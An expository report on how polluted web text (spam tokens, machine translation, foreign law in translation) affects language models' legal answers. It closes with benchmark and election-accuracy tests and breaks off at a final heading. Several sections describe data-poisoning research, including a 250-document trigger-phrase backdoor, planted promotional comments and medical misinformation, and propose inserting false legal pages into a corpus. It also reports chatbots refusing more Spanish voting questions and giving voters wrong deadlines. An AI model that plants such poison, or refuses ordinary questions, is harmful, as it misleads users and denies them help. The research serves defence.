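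The South Slavic team has a better method than most for separating texts by country. It assigns texts from sites with a national ending to that country's corpus, such as .hr to Croatian, and uses a specialised classifier for endings such as .com. The team criticises HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2 for containing no Montenegrin and more Bosnian than Serbian, which matches neither the number of speakers nor the team's own crawls. The national ending is also useful for legal text, because such text on a .ba site is more likely than not to be about the law of Bosnia and Herzegovina, whichever language label it gets. However, version 2.0 ignores numbers when it looks for near-identical paragraphs, so it could treat two paragraphs with different legal deadlines as copies, as CCNet does.

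### Gambling and pornography in Chinese vocabularies

Unlike FineWeb2 and CLASSLA-web, the corpora behind most commercial models are not open to inspection, but the models' vocabularies can hold clues to what the corpora contain. A model reads text as tokens, from a list its developer builds by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the list is full. A phrase of several Chinese characters becomes a token only if it is very frequent in the text used to build the list.

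*Problematic Tokens* (2024) was an early report of gambling and adult phrases in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One token translates roughly as "WeChat official account win the lottery every day". In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had six experts review every token of more than two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. OpenAI used the same vocabulary for several later models, including GPT-5.

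The share of such tokens was far lower in other models, at 1.00% for the Qwen models, 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3, and zero for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4. A heavily polluted vocabulary is therefore avoidable, even for a model trained on large amounts of Chinese web text.

The 46.6% is a share of long tokens only, and spam repeats the same long phrases far more than ordinary prose does, so the figure should not be read as the share of spam in GPT-4o's Chinese training data. In mC4, an open corpus that the researchers could examine directly, 2.14% of the Chinese text was polluted. When they estimated this share from the order of the tokens, they got 3.13%, which is too high by almost half. With the same method, they estimated that pages connected with one adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure, and the researchers present it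 as speculation.

The pollution has a measurable but narrow effect on the models. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones. When asked to repeat the tokens, it correctly repeated 96.0% of the normal ones and 54.2% of the polluted ones. The researchers suggest that the polluted phrases appeared in the pretraining data, mostly next to one another, but hardly ever in the post-training data. These findings don't concern law, and legal questions are unlikely to contain phrases such as gambling slogans.

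Zhang and colleagues describe a news page in mC4 whose article is mostly normal but has gambling phrases at the top and bottom, one of which appears 67 times. Spammers can do the same to a court's or law firm's website, so an auditor who discards every page containing gambling phrases might lose sound legal text. Languages other than Chinese are also affected. Oepen and colleagues found betting and adult phrases among the most frequent in several of their corpora, more prominently than in the previous release.

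### How much of the web is machine translation

The share of web text that is machine-translated varies so much by language that a single figure for the whole web would be of little use, and no one has a current one. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied sentences that appear online in many languages. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had made them. In languages with less text online, such content made up a large fraction of all the text online. The originals also seemed to be of low quality, as if someone had published weak English pages in dozens of languages.

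In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4. They checked the web addresses for signs that a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language identifier, and read pages from hundreds of sites. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, another 21.9% were in Hebrew, and the rest were fragments and unclassified small sites. Since mC4 is an older corpus, these translations predate today's chatbots, and a new crawl could easily contain more.

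The only evidence for Slovak is preliminary. Šuppa and colleagues ran their audit a fourth time with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. This run flagged 903,273 apparently machine-translated documents on the Slovak subdomains of foreign sites. That would be 3.4% of the corpus, but no native speaker has checked any of them.

Translated pages can be accurate. A good translation of a sound chemistry article is as accurate as the original, and the EU publishes its own laws in translation. The risks of translating legal text are more specific.

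### Foreign law in the reader's own language

Consider this passage, written for American readers:

> "Under state law, a company has 60 days to tell customers that their data has been stolen. If many people are affected, it must also notify the Attorney General." (invented example)

This is a fair summary of the rule in Texas. An American reader will take "state law" to mean the law of one of the fifty states, but a Slovak reading a literal translation will take it to mean the law of Slovakia. "Attorney General" becomes *generálny prokurátor*, the title of Slovakia's chief public prosecutor. Nothing in the translation identifies Texas. A Slovak company that followed it could write to the wrong office, miss the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator, and keep its customers waiting for up to 60 days.

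The invented error about the Munich clinic could have arisen this way without anyone misreading the law. The page also has a good chance of passing the usual checks. Its language is correct, it has no near-copy in Slovak, and a native speaker judging the text's quality would probably approve it. Only someone who compares the claim with Slovak and EU law will notice the problem, and will then code it as "wrong country".

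An auditor can make the search easier by using Katz and colleagues' method. A language code in the web address, such as "sk." at the start, often means the site has versions in other languages. The original version may name its country, or include a currency or company postal address that identifies it. The auditor can then calculate what share of translated legal pages name the country whose law they describe. A page that does so is harmless to a careful reader, and may even be useful.

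No published study seems to have trained a model on such pages and measured whether it then presents foreign rules as local ones. The closest test, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), examined models already in use. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual reader recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

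With no extra instructions, many answers were general or compared several countries. When told to give a single best answer, the models assumed the United States in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern. A Canadian who asks in English, or a Chinese speaker living in Germany, may therefore get rules that do not apply to them.

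This is weak evidence that translated pages did not strongly shape the models. If American law in Chinese translation had done so, more of the answers to Chinese prompts should have assumed the United States, and very few did. But the reader recorded only the country each answer invoked and did not check the rules it gave, so an answer that mentioned a Chinese ministry and then stated a Californian deadline would have counted as Chinese. Chinese also has a vast amount of original legal writing to outweigh the translations. The study did not include any smaller languages, which have much less.

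In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models that correctly answered nearly every question about a named country were much less reliable at matching several legal conclusions to the right countries. Neither this study nor Wang and Suresh's traces the confusion to training data, though Wang and Suresh list the mix of pretraining text as one possible cause of their results, alongside post-training, the wording of the translated prompts and hidden settings added by the companies that run the models.

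## Training models on known amounts of bad text

A model can give a wrong legal answer for several reasons besides bad pretraining text. To isolate the effect of that text, researchers train two models that differ only in the bad text they are trained on. Both models have the same size and design, share the rest of their training data, and train for the same number of steps. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the bad text is the cause.

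The comparison needs a model trained only on clean text because models make errors even without bad text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a model pretrained on error-free data would still make errors, especially on facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both models could therefore get a filing deadline wrong if only one page mentions it, and only the additional errors of the model trained with bad pages would be attributed to those pages.

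Results also vary by chance because training starts from random numbers, so researchers usually repeat each run several times. They must also decide whether the bad text replaces good text or is added to it. If it replaces good text, some of the harm may come from the missing good pages.

### How often a fact must appear

A wrong deadline can affect a model only if the model learns it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many times a model must see a fact, in any wording, to learn it. They trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave facts such as a birth date, university and employer, in sentences drawn at random from 50 templates per fact. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model had to store to reproduce them. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each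 fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

Newer work with more natural text supports these figures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models of 360 million parameters whose pretraining data included invented facts. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

*LMEnt* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in training does not alone determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and that when the fact first appears may also matter. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), earlier experiments showed that each exposure strengthens a model's knowledge of a fact a little, and that the gain fades unless the fact comes up again. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning can set in abruptly once the share of the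 training mix that contains the facts passes a threshold, and that the threshold frequency depends on the size of the model.

Models can use facts much better when their training text states them in varied wording. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models trained on only one fixed wording of each biography memorised it but could answer almost no questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on one repeated statement of a fact, the models often gave roughly the right answer, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking. The gap appeared on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with another. Models trained on varied examples did better.

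Deduplication removes identical copies of a wrong article but can miss reworded ones, and a model probably learns more from each reworded copy than from each identical one. A few hundred AI rewrites of an article that gives the wrong deadline could therefore do more harm than a thousand exact copies.

Frequency also matters for corrections. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that were trained further on updated facts after pretraining. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person, place or organisation appeared. Models never learned some updates about rare subjects, and even for common ones the gains faded with further training. If the EU changes its deadline for reporting data breaches, models have a fair chance of learning the new one because many people will write about it, but they are much less likely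 to learn about a change to a town's planning fees.

### Junk text and source names

Bad text can also do harm even when it is accurate, by taking up training that would otherwise teach the model useful facts. To measure this, Allen-Zhu and Li drew one-eighth of the training tokens from biographies they wanted a model to learn, and seven-eighths from biographies of 100 million other people. This second group was so large that most of its members appeared in training once or never, and the model learned practically nothing about them.

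The damage was severe for facts with few exposures. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, a model trained with junk stored as little as one-twentieth as much as a model trained without junk for the same number of exposures. More training closed most of the gap, but slowly. The model trained with junk stored one-third as much as that junk-free model after 300 exposures, two-thirds as much after 600, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000, when its training had taken 80 times as long as the junk-free model's.

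When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, it did the model no harm. Junk seems to do harm when it is so varied that the model keeps adjusting to it without ever learning it. By that reasoning, spam that repeats one gambling slogan should do little harm, while a content farm like the one in the Slovak corpus, where each page combines different fragments, should do more. Neither would have much effect on a model's knowledge of the 72-hour rule, because so many pages state it. The harm would be to its knowledge of rules that a corpus states only a hundred times or so, and an auditor who looked only for false claims would miss it.

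Allen-Zhu and Li also found a partial fix. They put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They didn't tell the model that the token marked useful text, but the loss of stored knowledge after 100 exposures still shrank from twentyfold to twofold. After 300 exposures, the model had stored as much as the one trained without junk.

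Several teams have since tried adding source names to real web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given each page's web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Simple quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more finely graded quality scores help, but add nothing once the model has the address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), full domain names worked much better than endings such as ".org" alone. The tests suggest that the benefit comes from grouping pages by source or topic.

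These results support the idea that source names make training more efficient, but they come from general tests. They don't show that a model gives the regulator's deadline when a content farm's page lists a different one.

### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further in two stages.

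In the first stage, the model learned about famous people under made-up names. Some sentences linked a name to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The rest of the training data consisted of questions and answers about the same names. Sentences with one tag always agreed with those answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), and sentences with the other tag never did. The model could therefore learn which tag was reliable without being told.

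The second stage introduced sentences about new people, with the same two tags but no questions and answers. When the researchers asked about these people, the model made more use of the sentences with the reliable tag. If it had learned only facts in the first stage, it should have absorbed both sets of sentences equally well. It had also learned which tag marked reliable sentences, and it applied this to claims it had no means of checking.

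The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It grew as the tags became more consistently reliable or unreliable, which is a problem for legal sources because most are right about some things and wrong about others. When the researchers asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on sentences with a third tag that was new to the model than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

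Later research on trust has mostly studied sources named in the prompt, not sources in the training data. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which reviews several such studies, models have systematic preferences among named sources and can adjust their trust when the prompt includes a source's past record. But they are poor at ignoring a bad source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt gave two models another predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question and that predictor's accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% (no better than guessing) or 0%. A model that misuses an explicit warning may do no better with a domain name it saw during pretraining, but the two tasks differ enough that this is only a reason for caution.

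### Consistent and scattered errors

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages that state the deadline for reporting a data breach, and half of them correctly give 72 hours. If the other 500 all give 96, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give each answer half the time. But if the wrong pages are evenly split among 24, 48, 96, 120 and 168 hours, each wrong answer appears on only 10% of the pages, and a model that picks the most likely answer will always give 72.

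More generally, if a share t of the pages is correct and the rest are evenly split among k wrong answers, the correct answer stays in front as long as:

t > (1 − t) / k, or t > 1 / (k + 1)

If the errors are split evenly among five wrong answers, the correct answer needs only just over a sixth of the pages to be the most common. A model that learns the most common answer would then be right without any preference for the truth.

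Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do have such a preference. The training data contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they all followed the same false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

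share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that reproduced the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a real but modest preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a consistent false rule.

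The model usually favoured consistent errors when they were in the majority. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it favoured it in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

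Krestnikov first explained the results by proposing that models favour whatever is simpler to describe, but withdrew this explanation after further tests. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main set of problems, and models did prefer the correct rule to one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution. Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to law, because a model can learn to calculate the answer to a problem but not a legal deadline. A test on Wikipedia text is a little closer to the legal case. When half the training paragraphs had every name replaced consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan", models again showed no preference for the true version.

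Both propaganda and careless writing can expose a model to consistent legal errors. Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood will publish the same one many times. Careless writers get different amounts and article numbers wrong, but they also make many of the same errors without coordinating. Writers who shorten Article 33 tend to omit the same exception. Explainers written in 2025 all give 2 August 2026 for the AI Act's high-risk rules, and anyone who mistakes the Digital Omnibus for law will write "96 hours".

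An auditor can therefore use the error codes to judge risk. Claims coded "missing exception" or "repealed or amended law" deserve more concern than their number alone would justify, and the varied mistakes coded "wrong rule" deserve less, unless many sites have copied the same mistake.

### Small doses of deliberate falsehood

Three teams have planted harmful text in pretraining data and measured the effects of different amounts. All three studied deliberate attacks, so their harmful text was more uniform than what content farms publish.

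Graf and colleagues, whose tests of filters showed that planted web comments can reach a corpus, also trained models on such comments. The comments favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on ordinary web text in which the comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then put each model through post-training with clean data and checked, before and after, how strongly it favoured the promoted company. The figures are percentage points above a clean model of the same size at the same stage:

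| Parameters | Dose 0.001%: before → after | Dose 0.01%: before → after | Dose 0.1%: before → after | Effect left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

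Before post-training, even the lowest dose had a clear effect on the larger models. This is probably because they trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more copies. If a comment has about 50 tokens, the training data at the lowest dose included roughly 500 comments for the smallest model and roughly 10,000 for the largest. At the highest dose, even the smallest model trained on about 50,000 comments, and the effect was about the same at every size.

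Post-training removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. At lower doses, the remaining share fell less with model size, and the largest model kept 18% to 21%. These remainders are small differences measured on 20 test items per pair of companies, so a remainder of 4% may not really differ from one of 14%.

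The format of the comments also mattered. The table covers comments laid out like a chat between a user and an assistant. At the highest dose, the effect remaining in the largest model was 2.2 points for comments with "Q:" and "A:" labels, and none for comments without labels. If this holds for facts, an exam dump might leave a larger effect than an article that makes the same claim, but the differences are small and the study measured preferences between companies.

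In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting a fixed number of documents (100, 250 or 500) in each model's training data rather than a fixed percentage. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

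Teaching a model the wrong breach deadline might take more than 250 pages. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so no clean document taught the model a different response to it, whereas many pages contradict "96 hours" by giving the correct deadline of 72. For a rule that thousands of pages describe, the share of wrong pages probably matters more than their number, as in Krestnikov's experiment. The number matters more when no other pages contradict a false claim. An invented court case is the clearest example, because hardly anyone publishes a page to point out that a case doesn't exist.

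The third study is the closest to law, because it concerns false statements of fact in a professional field. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training corpus, with medical misinformation that a chatbot had written in the style of research papers. The supplement describes models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 31.4 billion tokens, with false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the training data, and models of 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The researchers tested each model by having it continue short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and people reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for harmful content.

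Much lower doses also had an effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion (0.001%), led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the articles had not targeted. Yet the models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the problem.

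The articles made up only 0.001% of the corpus, but they were all about vaccines. If 0.01% of the corpus concerned vaccines, for instance, the articles would have made up about a tenth of the text on that subject. An auditor comparing a legal corpus with this study should likewise divide the false text on a rule by all the text on that rule, not by the whole corpus.

None of the three studies tested whether a false fact learned from bad text survives post-training, which is the case that matters most for legal answers. Alber and colleagues planted false facts but tested models that had not been trained as assistants. Graf and colleagues tested models after post-training, but they looked for a preference rather than a false fact. Their result gives some hope that post-training would also weaken a false legal claim. However, general post-training teaches a model how to respond, and it is unclear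 why that would affect whether the model gives a deadline as 72 or 96 hours.

### When bad text makes correction easier

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that removing bad text can be a mistake. The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on the same clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The amount of clean text never changed, so differences between the models came from the posts. The researchers then applied several methods for making the models less abusive and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100.

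The model trained on 10% forum posts was worse than the clean model before correction but better after it. On one of the two tests, where lower scores are better, it initially scored 49.5 compared with the clean model's 41.4. A simple instruction to be respectful reduced its score to 29.1 and the clean model's to 32.1. A form of post-training based on preferred and rejected answers reduced the scores to 27.5 and 38.9. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they wrote produced the largest gap. Even a weak adjustment reduced the 10% model's score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model, and barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. Increasing the share of forum posts beyond 10% made the corrected models worse again.

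Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent toxicity internally. A model trained on many abusive posts distinguishes abuse from other text more clearly, so a correction can target abuse without disturbing much else. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to false legal claims. Abusive posts have a lot in common, but a page giving 96 hours looks just like one giving 72, so a model has no basis for learning a general concept of "legally wrong". It might learn a concept of "content farm" from the style or the site name, and post-training could then teach it not to answer like one. That could help against careless sites, but probably not against a false page written in the style of a regulator. It would also work only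 if the model had learned the correct rule from somewhere else.

### An experiment with the 72-hour rule

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of this kind on a legal rule. The breach-reporting rule would suit one well, because a bad text can misstate its number or leave out its exception.

The researchers would start with about 52 billion tokens from an open corpus, enough for a model of 1.3 billion parameters at the ratio Graf and colleagues used. Smaller models would be cheaper, but learned trust in sources may not appear in them. The crawl should predate November 2025, when the 96-hour proposal came out. The researchers would search for existing pages on breach reporting, remove them, and add 1,000 pages of their own, each about 500 tokens long and differently worded. A thousand exposures should be enough for the clean model to learn the rule. These pages would make up about 0.001%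 of the corpus, the same as the lowest dose in the medical study. They would vary as follows:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| False pages out of 1,000 | 0, 100, 300, 500 or 700 |
| Error on the false pages | All give 96 hours; or equal numbers give 24, 48, 96, 120 and 168 hours; or all give 72 hours but omit the exception |
| Source names | None, or the name of an invented website at the top of every added page |

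Four doses, three kinds of error and two settings for source names make 24 versions. Two versions without false pages, one with source names and one without, serve as the comparison. A final version without any of the 1,000 pages would show how much the model learns from breach-reporting pages that the search missed. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours on four computing nodes, so running each of the 27 versions three times, 81 runs in all, would need roughly 2,900 node-hours. That is too much for most law faculties but modest for an AI company. A pilot could compare only the versions with 0 and 500 false pages.

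The invented websites need a track record. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model could learn which tag to trust only because other training data confirmed or contradicted the tagged statements. Each website could therefore also publish pages on other GDPR rules that the corpus still covers well, such as the one-month limit for answering people who ask for their data. The reliable sites would state these rules correctly, and the unreliable sites would misstate them. Every version of the corpus should include these pages, with or without the site names, so that the text is otherwise the same.

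The test questions would not mention any website, since users rarely do. They should cover:

- **Recall.** How long does a controller have to report a breach to the regulator?
- **Application.** A company discovers a notifiable breach at 9 a.m. on Monday. When does the 72-hour period end? (The question itself should leave out the figure, and the right answer is 9 a.m. on Thursday.)
- **The exception.** Must a company report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk?
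- **A neighbouring rule.** Does Article 34 set a number of hours for telling the people affected? A change here would show that the false pages affect more than their own subject, as in the medical study.

For the deadline, the researchers can use Krestnikov's measure, the probability of "72" divided by the total probability of 72 and the five wrong figures. With 300 false pages, a model that reproduces frequencies would score 70%. A higher score would mean that the model discounts the false pages to some extent, and comparing the versions with and without source names would show whether the names help. The researchers should also record what the model writes. With 700 false pages, a model that reproduces frequencies would still usually answer "72" if the errors were scattered, because each wrong figure would appear on only 140 pages and the right one on 300, but it would answer "96" if all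 700 false pages gave 96 hours.

Every model would then go through the same post-training, with no examples about data breaches, and answer the same questions again. The share of the effect that remains is:

R = (clean score after − affected score after) / (clean score before − affected score before)

If the false pages lower the score from 95% to 65% before post-training and from 96% to 84% after it, R, the drop after post-training divided by the drop before it, is 12 / 30, or 40%. R is meaningful only when the drop before post-training is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Otherwise, random variation could change R greatly.

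Two more runs could imitate a change in the law. Both would use 500 pages giving 72 hours and 500 giving 96. One run would mix them throughout training, and the other would present all the 72-hour pages first. If the order makes a large difference, developers could help models keep up with amendments by placing recent legal text late in training.

The researchers would also have to keep their false pages off the open web. Otherwise a crawler could collect them and add hundreds of carefully worded errors to a future training corpus.

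## Testing models' legal answers and tracing their errors

Controlled training runs measure how known bad text affects a model. An auditor more often starts with an error in a finished model's answer, such as a wrong legal deadline, and has to work out what caused it. The error may not come from a bad web page, and the likely causes depend partly on how accurately the model answers legal questions in general.

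### How well current models know the law

Many researchers have tested models on large sets of English-language tasks or on law school exam questions. LegalBench has 162 tasks covering six types of legal reasoning, according to *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026). *LEXam* (2025) draws its questions, in English and German, from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. Neither test checks whether an answer relies on the right version of a statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reviewed 53 legal tests from 19 jurisdictions and found none that checks this.

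Their own test uses 1,670 cases from three Thai courts. The model gets the facts and the date of the decision, and has to give the outcome, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. Three AI judges mark each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale, which allows at most 4 points for a wrong outcome. The researchers ran 33 models on 500 cases that they keep secret. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool that searched the law in force on the date of the decision, and then with the sections the court had relied on in the prompt. These are some of the scores as of 13 November 2026:

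| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.17 | 5.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 |

The first three are proprietary, and anyone can download the other four. Claude Fable 5.1 did better from memory than any downloadable model did with search. When the court's sections were in the prompt, the five best models scored 7.58 to 8.04, only slightly more than with search, so they lose little by having to find the law themselves. Search helped 27 of the 33 models. The six that did worse with it, including OpenThai 2.0 Legal, seldom or never used the search tool, or could not use what it found.

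The scores for answers given from memory are the most relevant to training data, but they may overstate models' knowledge of the statutes. Although the questions are secret, courts publish judgments, and a model trained on the judgment in a case may simply reproduce the outcome.

Models' scores vary similarly widely on German law. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models by having them write a complete legal opinion on each of 81 practice cases for the state examination in public law. Without search, the models scored between 4.81 and 76.42 out of 100. AI judges scored the opinions against reference solutions, so these are not exam marks.

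The researchers also asked the models to recite 200 statutory provisions. Models that recited the law better also tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on the provisions that the solutions cite most. When the researchers gave seven of the models the statutes cited in the solutions, the models' scores rose by only two to six points. The correlation doesn't prove that knowing the statutes produces better opinions, because a strong model may be good at both tasks for the same reasons. Supplying the text of a statute is also much more likely to fix an answer about a single deadline than a whole legal opinion.

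### What has changed since the early tests

TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, consists of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. One of the legal questions asks which relative people can't marry in California but can in many other countries. GPT-3 answered "first cousin", but California allows first cousins to marry. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models tended to do worst. The researchers suggested that larger models were better at imitating falsehoods that are common in their training text. The questions and answers have been online for years, so a model could now score well because it saw them in training.

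In 2024, the main concern was invented case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Search reduced the problem but did not end it. Zubaer and colleagues cite an evaluation of three commercial legal research tools with search, which found false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

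The best models now rarely invent sources, at least in Thai statute law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a downloadable model, invented 53.0% of its citations. Across all 33 models, Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 19,815 invented citations, of which 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist. The rest cited nonexistent sections of real laws.

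These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2024. The Thai check only confirmed that a cited section exists, while the 2024 studies also counted false statements about real cases. A model can cite Article 33 of the GDPR correctly and still get the deadline for reporting a data breach wrong.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Questions about voting rules have official answers, and they are a demanding test because the rules differ between US states and change between elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven chatbots, which she presents in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9%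 could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic pointed out that part of the research used Claude's API, the interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared API and website answers and found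 them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

Other tests give very different error rates:

- In 2024, expert testers rated about half of several models' answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*
- In autumn 2025, the error rate was 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). In early 2026 it was zero for both.
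- In May 2026, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That test belonged to a wider study of news topics, so its questions may have differed a good deal from those about voting logistics.

These figures don't show a trend, because the questions, chatbots and marking all differed. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because at least 79 of the 402 responses in that round were bare lists of links, which contained almost no text that could be wrong. The zero is also compatible with the October result, because States United didn't test Claude or Copilot, which together produced three-quarters of the clear errors in October.

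Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the week analysed. Still, a voter who gets a wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

Errors are easier to trace when testers separate outdated answers from false ones. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) rates 6% of answers to general questions in English as outdated, 6% as inaccurate and 16% as incomplete or unclear. Muse Spark, for example, twice gave 4 November as the date of the election, which was on 3 November. An outdated answer could come from a page that was correct when it was written, but any page that gave 4 November as the date of this election was wrong from the start.

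### Possible causes of a wrong deadline

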